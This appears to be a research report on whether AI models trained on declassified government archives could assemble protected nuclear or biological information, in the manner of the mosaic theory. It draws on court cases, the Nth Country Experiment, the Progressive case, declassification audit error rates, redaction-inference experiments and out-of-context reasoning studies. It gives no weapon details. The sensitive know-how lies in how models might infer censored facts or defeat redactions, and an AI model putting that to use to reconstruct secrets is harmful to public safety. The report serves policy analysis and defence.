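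The government argues that courts should defer to its specialists because they know what adversaries already have and what they are looking for, while a judge sees only a few pieces of information. An appeals court wrote in 1972 that what seems "trivial to the uninformed" may matter greatly to someone with a broad view. Courts do set some limits on this deference. According to Midpage's *Scudder v. Central Intelligence Agency*, an agency must justify withholding in specific detail, and its explanation must be plausible.

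Pozen accepted that courts should defer to expertise but did not want them to abandon review. When interviewed, Pozen knew of only one freedom of information case that the government had lost after making a mosaic argument. In that case, a reporter had asked for summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that delay notice to the target, and the court did not believe that totals would help anyone avoid a search. The government's record is weaker evidence about the mosaic argument than it might seem, since, as Pozen acknowledged, the government wins most national security cases anyway.

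Courts still accept the mosaic theory argument. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on it when it upheld the FBI's decision to withhold records from a man who described himself as its informant, according to Casemine's *More Than Mere Deference*. The order does not bind later courts. The FBI has also had to defend its handling of a request for its own records about mosaic theory. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit found that the bureau had not adequately explained how it handled the files its search turned up.

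Pozen's objection applies to AI as well. The claim that a model might combine these records into something dangerous is as hard to disprove as the claims agencies made in court. But an agency can test a model, which it cannot do with an unknown foreign analyst. It could give the model the records and check whether it produces anything dangerous, although a negative result would not prove that the records were safe.

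### Aggregation and inference in databases

Computer scientists met the same difficulty when they began designing databases for users with different clearances, and they distinguished two problems. In the aggregation problem, a set of records needs more protection than any one record in it, as when an agency will give out single telephone numbers but not its whole staff directory. In the inference problem, a user works out hidden data from data they are allowed to see.

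Averages can cause an inference problem. Suppose a database provides average salaries for groups but hides individual salaries. The ten employees of a library earn $60,000 on average, or $600,000 together. The nine employees other than the head librarian earn $58,000 on average, or $522,000 together, so the head librarian must earn $78,000.

Designers can block questions about very small groups, but both groups here are fairly large. They can log what each user has asked and refuse a question whose answer would reveal the secret when combined with earlier answers, although two users can still pool what they learn. They can also apply the keystone principle and hide one of the facts the inference depends on. None of these methods accounts for everything a user already knows from elsewhere.

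A query log could help with retrieval, but not once a model has trained on the whole collection.

The federal government's open data policy of May 2013 required agencies to consider, before releasing potentially sensitive data, whether someone could combine it with other public data to identify a person or create a security concern. The other data could come from any source and be in any medium. The policy noted that the risk would change as more data and better technology became available, and it left the analysis to each agency.

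This check goes further than section 1.7(e) because it includes information outside the agency's own collection. The policy required agencies to look for dangerous combinations but gave them no reliable way to find them all. Nobody can list all the world's public data, and a dataset that was safe in 2013 might not be safe when combined with data published since.

### Is a training corpus or a model a compilation?

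Neither section 1.7(e) nor the nuclear compilation rule mentions AI, but a training corpus, the material a model learns from, fits the idea of a compilation fairly well. A NASA rule in LegalFix's *§ 1203.302* defines compilations as an aggregate of existing unclassified items, which also describes a corpus of released reports. To classify the corpus under section 1.7(e), an official would still have to identify a particular relationship that it reveals. Under the nuclear rule, its selection, arrangement or completeness might be enough, if a guide or the director of classification supported that decision.

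How the team prepares the corpus may also matter. A bulk copy of every released report resembles Quist's alphabetical directory. But the Genesis Mission plans to select and link historic nuclear records, which would add substantive value in Quist's terms. Some of the links could be classified associations.

The rules fit a finished model less well, because its weights do not hold the reports as separate items. A person can read a compilation and see what it reveals, but a model reveals a relationship only if someone asks a suitable question, and its answer may differ the next time. The rules do not specify whether a model "reveals" a secret that it could produce but has not yet produced.

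Officials may not need the compilation rule to act. If a model's answer contains Restricted Data, the answer is classified because of its content, whatever the status of the training documents. The department also requires a review before anyone publicly releases material that may contain Restricted Data, even if the material is based on the open literature. That requirement might well apply to a laboratory that wanted to publish a model. Reviewers would have to question the model and judge its answers, because they could not read its weights as they would read a report.

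Outside the nuclear field, much depends on who made the model, because the executive order does not cover purely private information. A materials or biology model that a company built for the Department of Energy could qualify for classification, but one that the company trained independently on released records probably would not.

Quist wrote that people who classify information should always assume that the reader is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with everything already released on the subject. Few people fit that description, but a model trained on a whole archive might come close if it is good at out-of-context inference. By Quist's reasoning, if the model worked out a secret from properly released records, reviewers should have held back at least one of them. The government probably could not get back a record that was already public, but it might still be able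 to restrict the model.

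## Have people assembled protected knowledge from open sources?

In three American cases from the 1960s and 1970s, people working without classified documents wrote accounts of nuclear weapons that the government then treated as secret. They came close to being the expert reader Quist told classifiers to expect.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The most careful of the three was a secret project at the Livermore laboratory in California. France had become the fourth country to test a nuclear weapon in 1960, and American analysts worried about an unknown "Nth country" that might be next. From 1964 to 1967, the laboratory tested whether such a country could design a credible weapon from unclassified sources alone. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the laboratory concluded that it could.

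David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates, started the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The physicists could use the open literature and unclassified computing and technical support from the laboratory. They held security clearances anyway, because the born-secret doctrine would apply to any design they produced.

The managers allowed the physicists to communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because an experienced designer's raised eyebrow might have revealed whether an idea was right.

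The team had a final design after about three person-years of work, and the design underwent a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang". The State Department called the design workable in a notice.

Nobody built the bomb they designed, so the verdict on the design rests on expert judgement. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested not. The laboratory hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers had not known. The imaginary country was simply assumed to have laboratories and a weapons factory. Facilities to make the nuclear material would have cost about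 $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run.

It is also unclear how far the result demonstrates the mosaic effect. The physicists recorded possible security leaks they noticed at the laboratory and in the open literature. If any of these leaks helped, the team succeeded partly because someone had failed to protect a fact, not just by combining harmless ones. Their general skill in physics may also explain most of their success. Outsiders cannot tell, because the reviewers who released the report removed the details of the leaks, the main conclusions and most of the design.

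The reviewers also removed the bibliography, although the publications in it were unclassified. This makes sense if the list is a compilation, because it shows which publications in an enormous literature were useful to a designer. In Quist's terms, the physicists had added substantive information by choosing those publications.

### A student paper at Princeton

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, attempted something similar alone. He needed a good mark in an arms control seminar that the physicist Freeman Dyson taught with Harold Feiveson. Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column in the university's alumni magazine, that Phillips gathered what was in the public domain, guessed at one missing part, and got an A. Zhang and Henderson report in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the government classified his paper and made it illegal to distribute.

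Phillips concluded that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". The evidence for this is weak. Dyson was marking a term paper, people at Princeton argued for months about whether the design would work, and nobody tested it. The classification does not show that the design would work either, because a flawed design could count as Restricted Data as easily as a good one.

The guess is the most interesting step for the mosaic effect because Phillips went beyond what the sources stated. Lange's account does not establish whether the guess was right.

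### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, wrote an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. He had interviewed scientists and Department of Energy employees, and said that all the information came from unclassified sources. In March 1979 the government invoked the Atomic Energy Act and asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication.

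The government made two arguments that do not fit together very well. It said that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published. It also said that the article could be dangerous even if its information was publicly available, because it explained together several concepts that nobody had previously disclosed side by side. The second argument applies the mosaic theory to a private author instead of the government's own files. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same material, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

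In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He found concepts in the article that did not appear to be public. The physicist Hans Bethe had said in a sworn statement that they were not in the public literature, and that scientists outside the government's weapons programmes probably did not know them. The ruling therefore depends less on the combination argument than one might expect.

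Warren did give weight to what the author had added. Even if some facts were public, someone had to recognise which were relevant, ask the right questions and guess correctly. Warren mentioned G. I. Taylor as an example of what a skilled person could do. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in a magazine.

Warren thought the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. Warren's concern was that the article might let a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get its weapon sooner. Warren pointed out that in the late 1930s French physicists had overlooked an elementary point in their equations, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Warren also reasoned that a later court could correct the mistake of wrongly silencing a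 magazine, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war.

The injunction lasted about six months. *The Progressive* appealed, and physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Another newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that disclosed the secret. The government then gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. The appeals court never ruled on the argument about combined concepts, and the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) lists the case as "DISMISSED".

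Nobody ever showed that the article would have helped another country. The Argonne letter also seems to weaken Warren's finding that the key concepts were not public. The lawsuit may have made things worse. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it, since suing over an article suggests that the article is correct. Because Morland interviewed people, the case is not a clean test of what documents reveal. Even a careful scientist can give something away in an interview, which is why Livermore had insisted on communicating in writing.

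Zhang and Henderson think a court could apply the same reasoning to AI, although Warren's ruling does not bind other courts. They see "a high chance" that the law would treat a model's answer as Restricted Data if the model put together nuclear weapons information from public text. They suggest that an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, might itself be born secret if users could retrieve the information from it. If a company kept the model behind effective filters, perhaps only its answers would be born secret. They expected the issue to become pressing as models approached the ability of a physics undergraduate like Phillips, a level that leading models are now well past.

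### From a paper design to a working device

All three cases produced documents, and even a document that experts find credible is far from being a weapon. Frank made this point in the Livermore briefings. He thought most technical people would consider it much harder to transfer understanding than to pass on "a few pieces of paper", which many people after the war had believed could carry the secret of the bomb to another country.

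The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi developed this idea into a theory. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* gives their definitions. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", and people mostly acquire it through practice or from someone who already has it. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that weapons design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb.

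Their evidence is mostly historical. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts how Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first bomb, and Soviet scientists set out to copy it. They took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Some of that time was spent producing the nuclear material in a country devastated by the war, so missing skill does not explain the whole delay.

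When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had full access to what Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's 2013 article in a CIA journal, attributes this partly to the designers' inexperience, but adds that they were deliberately trying designs very different from those of Los Alamos. The article also describes Pakistan, which reportedly received bomb blueprints from China in 1982 and still had to learn how to build the bomb.

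The Nth Country Experiment poses a problem for this theory. Dennis says the American laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Dobson and Selden had no such training, and Livermore's experts accepted their design after three years. However, they were only trying to design a fairly simple weapon for a small country. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

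Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and more expensive but probably does not stop it. This is close to Warren's view of the article. If good documents shorten a programme by some years and missing skill lengthens it, secrecy and inexperience both give other governments time to act.

### Skill and organisation in biology

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biological weapons in the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. According to reviews by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, the book's main claim is that obtaining a dangerous agent is much easier than turning it into a weapon. Written procedures leave out a great deal. Scientists usually adapt them and rarely record the changes, so a procedure often comes to a new laboratory with someone who can demonstrate it. Skill in one specialism also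 does not transfer easily to another.

Organisation matters as much as individual skill. The American programme ran for almost three decades without producing a weapon that suited the military's needs. The Soviet programme had more money and staff but also fell short of its aims, partly because secrecy and political pressure kept teams apart and encouraged them to falsify results. The programmes of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo were smaller and did worse. Leaders often chose people for loyalty instead of competence.

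The reviewers admired the book but found gaps. Jacques Hymans objected that it never defines success, so readers cannot tell how much protection the barriers provide. In 1979, an accidental release from a Soviet facility might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the town. Yet by the book's account, the Soviet programme was still years from large-scale testing of the weapon involved. Barriers that keep an army from getting a reliable weapon may therefore not prevent a disaster. Alexander Montgomery thought the Soviet programme had so many problems that its failures are a poor test of what genetic engineering could do in a better-run programme.

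### Could AI supply the missing skill?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since extended the argument to AI. According to a George Mason University (2024) summary of a podcast interview, new technologies, including AI, do not overcome the barrier because they create problems that take new kinds of expertise to solve.

One reply is that tacit knowledge includes things people could put into words but have not. For example, an experienced colleague can often explain why an experiment keeps failing, although nobody can explain balance well enough to teach cycling in writing. Unlike a printed report, an AI model might do some of what the colleague does, by answering a beginner's questions at each step and suggesting what went wrong.

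Equipment can also reduce the skill a task requires. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. AI that controls automated laboratories, as planned under the Genesis Mission, could reduce the skill required further, although the government can decide who uses its own laboratories.

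Old laboratory records make the reply somewhat stronger. Published papers tend to leave out small adjustments and failed attempts, but notes, photographs and operating data may preserve some of them. The Department of Energy wants to digitise these records, among others. A model trained on them might help users avoid unworkable approaches better than one trained only on published papers.

Advice still cannot provide materials, factories or a competent organisation. The National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material the biggest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, and better guidance would only help a country that could already make or obtain that material. In biology the materials are easier to get, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley regards know-how as the main obstacle. If AI models can pass on practical skill, they would therefore weaken the tacit-knowledge argument most in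 biology. Researchers can test whether models pass on this skill by comparing people who have a model's help with people who do not.

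## How are records cleared for release, and what slips through?

Phillips, Morland and the Livermore physicists relied heavily on material that the government had already released, some of which may have been released by mistake. A model trained on an open archive would start from the same kind of material, so what it could learn depends on which records officials clear for release and how often they make mistakes.

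### From secret to public

Most national security information is declassified automatically with age. In 1995, President Clinton introduced automatic declassification after 25 years, and Executive Order 13526 keeps the rule for records of permanent historical value. Suppose an official had stamped the 1987 report on rusty pipes Confidential because the office building had a secret purpose. If archivists judged the report worth keeping permanently, it became unclassified on 31 December 2012, even if nobody had reviewed it.

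To keep the report secret for longer, an agency had to claim an exemption. The order allows exemptions on nine grounds, such as that release would expose a human intelligence source or help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Most exemptions end after 50 years. After that, the order by itself protects only the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. To keep anything else secret, an agency must persuade the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials. The next limit is 75 years. In August, ISOO (2026) published an updated list of the exemptions the panel has approved.

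Many records contain information from more than one agency. If the pipe report quoted an intelligence cable, the laboratory could not release the quotation on its own. It would have to refer the report to the agency that wrote the cable and wait for an answer. A record that quotes several agencies may need an answer from each.

Anyone can also ask an agency to review a particular classified record and take a refusal to the appeals panel. According to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August, and over half were filed because an agency had missed a deadline.

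Restricted Data needs a separate check because its classification never expires. The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data*, which Congress re-enacted in December 2025, requires the agency holding a record to review it page by page before declassifying it, unless the record is "highly unlikely" to contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. If the reviewer finds any, the record stays secret until the Secretary of Energy and the head of that agency agree it is suitable for declassification.

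Reviewers then black out whatever must stay secret and release the rest. Even a fully declassified record may not become public, because the controls on unclassified information still apply. Reviewers mostly take records one at a time, so the rules on compilations come into play only if somebody notices a link between records.

### The Kyl-Lott re-review

In 1998 Senator Jon Kyl and other Senate Republicans feared that the 25-year rule was releasing nuclear secrets, according to a newspaper report reproduced in FAS's *January 2000 News* (2000). In response, Congress required the page-by-page check and asked the Department of Energy to report every accidental release it knew of. A year later, Congress extended the check to files that agencies had already declassified, FAS noted. These provisions are known as Kyl-Lott, after Kyl and Trent Lott, then the Senate majority leader.

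In the first audit, the Department of Energy (1999) examined about 948,000 pages that other agencies had declassified and found documents, totaling about 14,890 pages, that contained protected nuclear information. Reviewers had cleared some of these documents even though they carried the correct nuclear markings. The department's auditors also stopped the release of about 22,500 more pages. By late 1999 the department had 44 reviewers at the National Archives and had trained more than 860 officials from other agencies.

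The department found compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the information. That information was about where the United States had deployed weapons in the early 1950s, not how to design or produce them. This is weak evidence that nobody else benefited, since a foreign government would have no reason to announce what it had read. The department argued that even minor details can help an adversary, because official records are more credible than other sources and the adversary can combine them with what it already has.

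Later audits covered far more pages and usually found far fewer protected pages, but the rate varied widely. The Department of Energy (1999) counted about 40 protected pages among the next 52 million. In July 2006, FAS's *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) described an audit that found nine in over 2.5 million. Two months later, Steven Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006) described one that found 736 in about 465,000, a rate more than 400 times as high.

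| Audit | Pages examined | Protected pages found | Found per million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, 1999 | 948,000 | 14,890 | 15,700 | Department of Energy |
| Second report, December 1999 | 52 million | 40 | 0.8 | Department of Energy |
| Third report | 100 million | 840 | 8.4 | Department of Energy |
| Early 2006 | 2.5 million | 9 | 3.6 | FAS |
| Twenty-second report, August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1,600 | Aftergood |
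| Twenty-fifth report | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 300 | Department of Energy |

The swings probably reflect which boxes the reviewers opened. The first audit covered incidents that officials already knew about, and its count seems to include every page of an affected document. In the huge early audits, reviewers often only sampled the pages that were reported as "examined". By the spring of 2001 the department had sampled about 200 million pages and set aside only about 30 million of them to be read page by page.

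William Burr (2006) added up the results in *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, written for the National Security Archive. The department had surveyed more than 200 million pages, withdrawn 6,640 of them (about one in 31,000) and spent $22 million, or $3,313 for each page withdrawn. The total of 6,640 is smaller than the first report's count alone, so it evidently leaves that audit out.

Burr doubted that most of the withdrawn pages were worth finding. Most held Formerly Restricted Data, such as the numbers and locations of old weapons. In the twenty-fifth report, 854 of the 1,193 pages also fell into this category. Reviewers elsewhere in the government were also blacking out missile totals that four defence secretaries had published during the Cold War. Burr thought it understandable to search for weapon design information, but wanted guidelines to focus the search on what was truly sensitive.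 Aftergood (2007), in *Various Resources*, objected to the premise that no disclosure is tolerable, however old or obsolete the information. On this view, the policy wasted reviewers' time on trivia.

The counts therefore overstate how much dangerous material got out, although they also leave out any pages that the second set of reviewers missed.

If the average rate of one page in 31,000 applied to a training archive of 100 million pages, a model would train on more than 3,000 protected pages. Most would probably be harmless, and the model might memorise none of them, but its developers would not know which pages they were. The true rate for the Department of Energy's records could be higher, since they contain more nuclear information than the State Department's files, or lower, since the Energy Department's reviewers know the subject better.

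### Releases that the government took back

In 1978 a researcher at a Los Alamos library open to the public found documents that should have been secret. The government had declassified them by mistake in a programme that cleared nearly 1.5 million documents between 1971 and 1976. GAO, Congress's auditor, investigated and reported in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) that some of the documents were sensitive enough to damage American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The programme had taken many short cuts to save time. It had split the review between different groups, and some reviewers lacked a background in classification.

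LegiStorm's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979) reports that officials rechecked one group of documents and found that about 6% should have stayed secret. At that rate, the whole programme would have released 90,000 documents by mistake, though this estimate may be too high because officials may have rechecked a group that already looked suspicious. Even so, 6% is far higher than the error rate in any of the later audits. A programme that has to clear a large archive quickly for AI training would be similarly tempted to rush its reviews.

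If the withdrawal of old biological weapons reports was a failure, it was a different kind. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, the federal government withdrew thousands of technical reports on biological and chemical weapons that it had long made available to the public. In March 2002 the White House told agencies to re-examine how they protected information about weapons of mass destruction.

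The reviewers who released those reports had not necessarily broken any rule. They worked when officials were less worried about terrorists, and the standard later changed. Careful reviewing cannot prevent such a change, and the libraries and private readers who already had copies could keep them. Biology is especially exposed to these reversals because it has no equivalent of Restricted Data.

In 2006 the U.S. government released documents faster than it could review them. That March, under pressure from members of Congress, it began posting papers that American forces had captured in Iraq. The members hoped volunteers would help translate and study them. The government closed the website in November after weapons experts warned that some of the papers contained sensitive nuclear information. By then the site had been open for about eight months, and visitors could have copied the papers.

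Accidental publication does not always do harm. In 2009, congressional auditors spent five months reviewing the mistaken release of a 267-page document about civilian nuclear sites. They found no damage to national security and no need for extra protection at the sites, according to *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The auditors still recommended stricter procedures, which FAS found surprising.

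### Why a release cannot be undone

In FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first "declassification" of atomic information. After the bombing, officials could no longer keep secret that such a bomb was possible.

A paper document is easier to withdraw after release than a downloaded dataset. The Department of Energy could remove 6,640 pages from an archive's shelves, and staff there might know who had asked to see the boxes. Some readers may have made copies, but probably not many. When part of a dataset is withdrawn, anyone who still has the original file can see which part was removed and so where to look for sensitive material.

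Once engineers have trained a model on a document, deleting the document from the dataset does not change the model's weights. The engineers can train a new model without it, which may cost as much as the first one did, or they can attempt unlearning. If they have published the weights, other people's copies will keep whatever the model learned. So will any models that other developers have trained on the public dataset, perhaps without telling anyone.

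A correct decision to release a record can also become unsafe later. Adam Klein (2024), in *AI and Declassification*, compares releasing documents to encrypting data that an enemy may store until it has a better computer. A redacted report that is safe against this year's models may reveal sensitive information to next year's. Klein, a former chair of the federal board that oversees privacy in counter-terrorism, was writing about intelligence records, but his argument applies at least as well to scientific ones, because physical constants don't go out of date as spies' cover stories do.

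### A test of what to hold back

Nobody can withdraw what is already public, so a reviewer can only choose what to add to it. Rollings and Oard (2025) built an experiment around that choice in *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*.

The government released a 1987 White House message twice, with different parts blacked out. One version mentioned a discussion of Egypt's debts. The other hid the reference to Egypt but left in a question about whether two American aircraft carriers were nuclear-powered. A newspaper had earlier reported that Egypt had let a nuclear-powered ship through the Suez Canal. From the two versions and the newspaper report, a reader can work out that the United States was considering debt relief in return for passage through the canal. Software can catch inconsistent redactions by finding earlier releases of the same document, but it is much harder to search everything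 ever published for facts that might fit together.

The experiment used 4,000 questions about ordinary Wikipedia topics, with each answer standing in for a secret. Each question came with ten paragraphs and was written so that answering it required facts from two of them. Rollings and Oard put one of those two paragraphs in a "review set", which represented a record awaiting release. The other nine formed the "public set", which the reviewer could not change. In one example, the secret is that Jack Lemmon won a best actor award. The two facts that reveal it are that Lemmon had the lead role in *The Apartment* and that the film's lead actor won the award.

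A model first tried to answer the question from all ten paragraphs. If it succeeded, the researchers asked again with just one sentence of the review paragraph blacked out, and repeated this for each sentence, usually about four. If blacking out a sentence made the model fail, that counted as a successful redaction.

Beam Retriever, a program designed for questions of this type, performed best, answering 2,722 of the 4,000 correctly. Removing one sentence was enough to stop it on 639 of these, but it still answered the other 2,083 whichever sentence the researchers removed. The language model GPT-4o, with the most successful of three prompts, answered 2,370 correctly and could still answer 1,380 of them whichever sentence was removed.

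In some of the 2,083 cases, two sentences in the review paragraph gave away the same fact, and a reviewer might have hidden it by removing both. In others, the public paragraphs were enough by themselves to reveal the fact. The model may also have learned some of the answers in training, since developers train language models on Wikipedia. A model could not learn a real secret that way unless the secret had already leaked.

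Trying every deletion is practical with four sentences but not with millions, so Rollings and Oard also asked the language models directly which sentence to remove. Among the cases where some redaction would work, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 each chose a good one 54% of the time. When they could name two sentences, GPT-4o's choices included a good one 49% of the time and Llama's 62%. The researchers judged this to be about as good as chance. Two random picks from four sentences would include a single critical sentence half the time, while one random pick would reach 54% only if about half the sentences in a typical paragraph were good choices. Beam Retriever's own suggestions were good in 94% of the cases where it could be stopped.

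Redactions that stopped one model often failed against another. Even when the researchers let GPT-4o try every deletion, the redactions it chose were less than half as effective against Beam Retriever as the best possible ones. This is a problem for an agency, which cannot know which model a reader will use.

A second experiment replaced text with a knowledge graph, a network of facts that each link one thing to another. The researchers chose 150 links as secrets and had three models rank each secret among 100 false alternatives. Each secret scored 1/*r*, where *r* is its rank, and the average score measured exposure. If removing a fact pushes a secret from first place to second, its score falls by 0.5, while a drop from tenth to eleventh lowers it by only about 0.009.

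All three models could infer 21 of the 150 secrets from public facts alone, so no redaction could help. None of the models could infer another 46, and for 35 more, no single redaction was enough. In the remaining 48 cases, one redaction made a difference to at least one model. The model that was best at inferring secrets was not the best at choosing what to hide from the others. Redaction worked somewhat better, making a difference in 72 cases, when the researchers picked secrets that clustered around the same subjects, as secrets in a laboratory archive probably would.

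The experiment used film awards, which are very different from metallurgy, and a real archive may need several redactions to protect one secret. It also used GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have surpassed. Newer models would probably infer more, but the experiment gives little reason to assume that they would improve as much at choosing redactions. Rollings and Oard argue that even an imperfect tool could help, because the alternative is often a backlog that nobody reviews.

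### AI in the review room

The backlog is about to get much worse. Klein notes that the Clinton presidential library holds 4 terabytes of digital records, while the Obama library holds 250 terabytes. In 2023 Congress told the executive branch to research AI for classification and declassification. The State Department had already trained models on its reviewers' past decisions, and by August 2024 the department had used them to review more than 450,000 diplomatic cables.

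Other agencies have followed more cautiously. In 2025 a University of Maryland laboratory that works for the intelligence agencies was testing AI on real data to find models suitable for declassification work, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The CIA also showed the board several tools it uses to speed up review and release. The board, which advises the President and Congress, gives no error rates for any of them. ISOO's March notice on AI requires these systems to run on closed networks.

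AI is also spreading to freedom of information requests, whose backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. In September, *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent, 2026) reported on those plans and warned that agencies might end up withholding more. In late November, *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches 'radical transparency' website* (Robles, 2026) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services was testing AI on its requests. That department includes the National Institutes of Health, which runs the biomedical branch of the Genesis Mission.

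The same tool could produce more openness or less, depending on whether people review the pages it flags. Suppose 33 pages in a million contain protected information, which is close to the average rate in the Kyl-Lott audits, and a tool catches 95% of protected pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 31 protected pages and about 10,000 harmless ones. It will also miss about two protected pages, which will be released whether or not people review the flagged ones. If people read the flagged pages, they have about 10,000 to check instead of a million, and the agency can release almost everything. If an overstretched agency withholds whatever the tool flags, it withholds about 10,000 harmless pages along with the 31 protected ones.

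A tool that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat them. If earlier reviewers blacked out missile totals that anyone could look up, the tool would learn to do the same.

The more serious worry is that readers can use AI too. Seldon's *Research Highlights Freedom of Information Act Risks in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a thesis by Melanie Simmons, a statistician at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, who argued that AI could combine separate releases to reveal sensitive information. Agencies cannot easily guard against this by screening requesters, because the law does not require people to say why they want a record. Klein adds that foreign governments may use models to guess redacted text. Blacking out a passage helps them a little, since it shows how long the missing text is.

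As a partial remedy, Klein suggests replacing redacted words with a short general description in brackets, as two Canadian oversight bodies already do. This hides the length of the redacted text, but it works only for new documents, and readers no longer see the original page. Releasing summaries instead of documents would give a model less to learn from but would damage public trust more. Klein rejects any drastic cut in what the public can see about intelligence programmes.

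Klein discusses a proposal by William Colby, a former CIA director, to release information that voters need for political decisions and withhold technical detail that they don't. Klein doubts that officials would keep to this distinction, because they would treat doubtful cases as technical. Nearly everything in a laboratory archive is technical, so Colby's rule would close most of the records that the Genesis Mission wants to use.

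Simmons and Klein both want agencies to use AI to test their own releases before anyone else can. Klein points out that a realistic test would have to include whatever an adversary probably already has, and warns that passing it would provide "limited assurance at best". The test also depends on how well a model can connect facts that are far apart in its training data.

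## Can a model infer what no training document states?

An archive-trained model could reveal a protected fact by repeating a memorised document or by inferring the fact from training documents that do not state it (out-of-context inference). If the relevant documents are in its prompt, the model can reason from their text directly and needs neither ability. A user who sees only the answer may not be able to tell which of the three happened.

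### When models memorise

A model is much more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs hundreds of times in its training data than one that occurs once, though models sometimes memorise text that occurs only once, particularly if it is unusual. Larger models memorise more of the same text than smaller ones. Users are also more likely to extract a passage if they supply the words that come before it.

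A model is less likely to reproduce a sensitive sentence from a single report than standard wording that appears in thousands. But the same finding may appear in a draft, a quarterly report and a conference paper, and engineers who fine-tune a model on a small collection often train it on the same documents several times.

A model can also store a sentence without being able to use it. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. They worded each biography in five ways because earlier research had found that models need this variety to answer questions reliably about what they have stored. After fine-tuning on questions about single facts, a model answered at least 97% of such questions correctly. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a small model trained on Wikipedia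 answered only 13.4% of 7,731 factual questions correctly, probably because most of the facts had little support in the text. Fewer than half of the facts linked two things that appeared together in the text at least ten times.

### The unknown city

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives a simple example of out-of-context inference. A model has to say who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, without writing out any reasoning. It presumably combines the facts that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure a model did not memorise the answer, so many experiments use invented names.

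*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported the first direct test of whether a model could recover a censored fact from scattered hints. The identity of a city stood in for the dangerous fact. The researchers renamed Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements about its distance and direction from other cities, such as that it was 16,900 km from Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km from Paris, so no single statement was enough to identify it. The researchers did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each.

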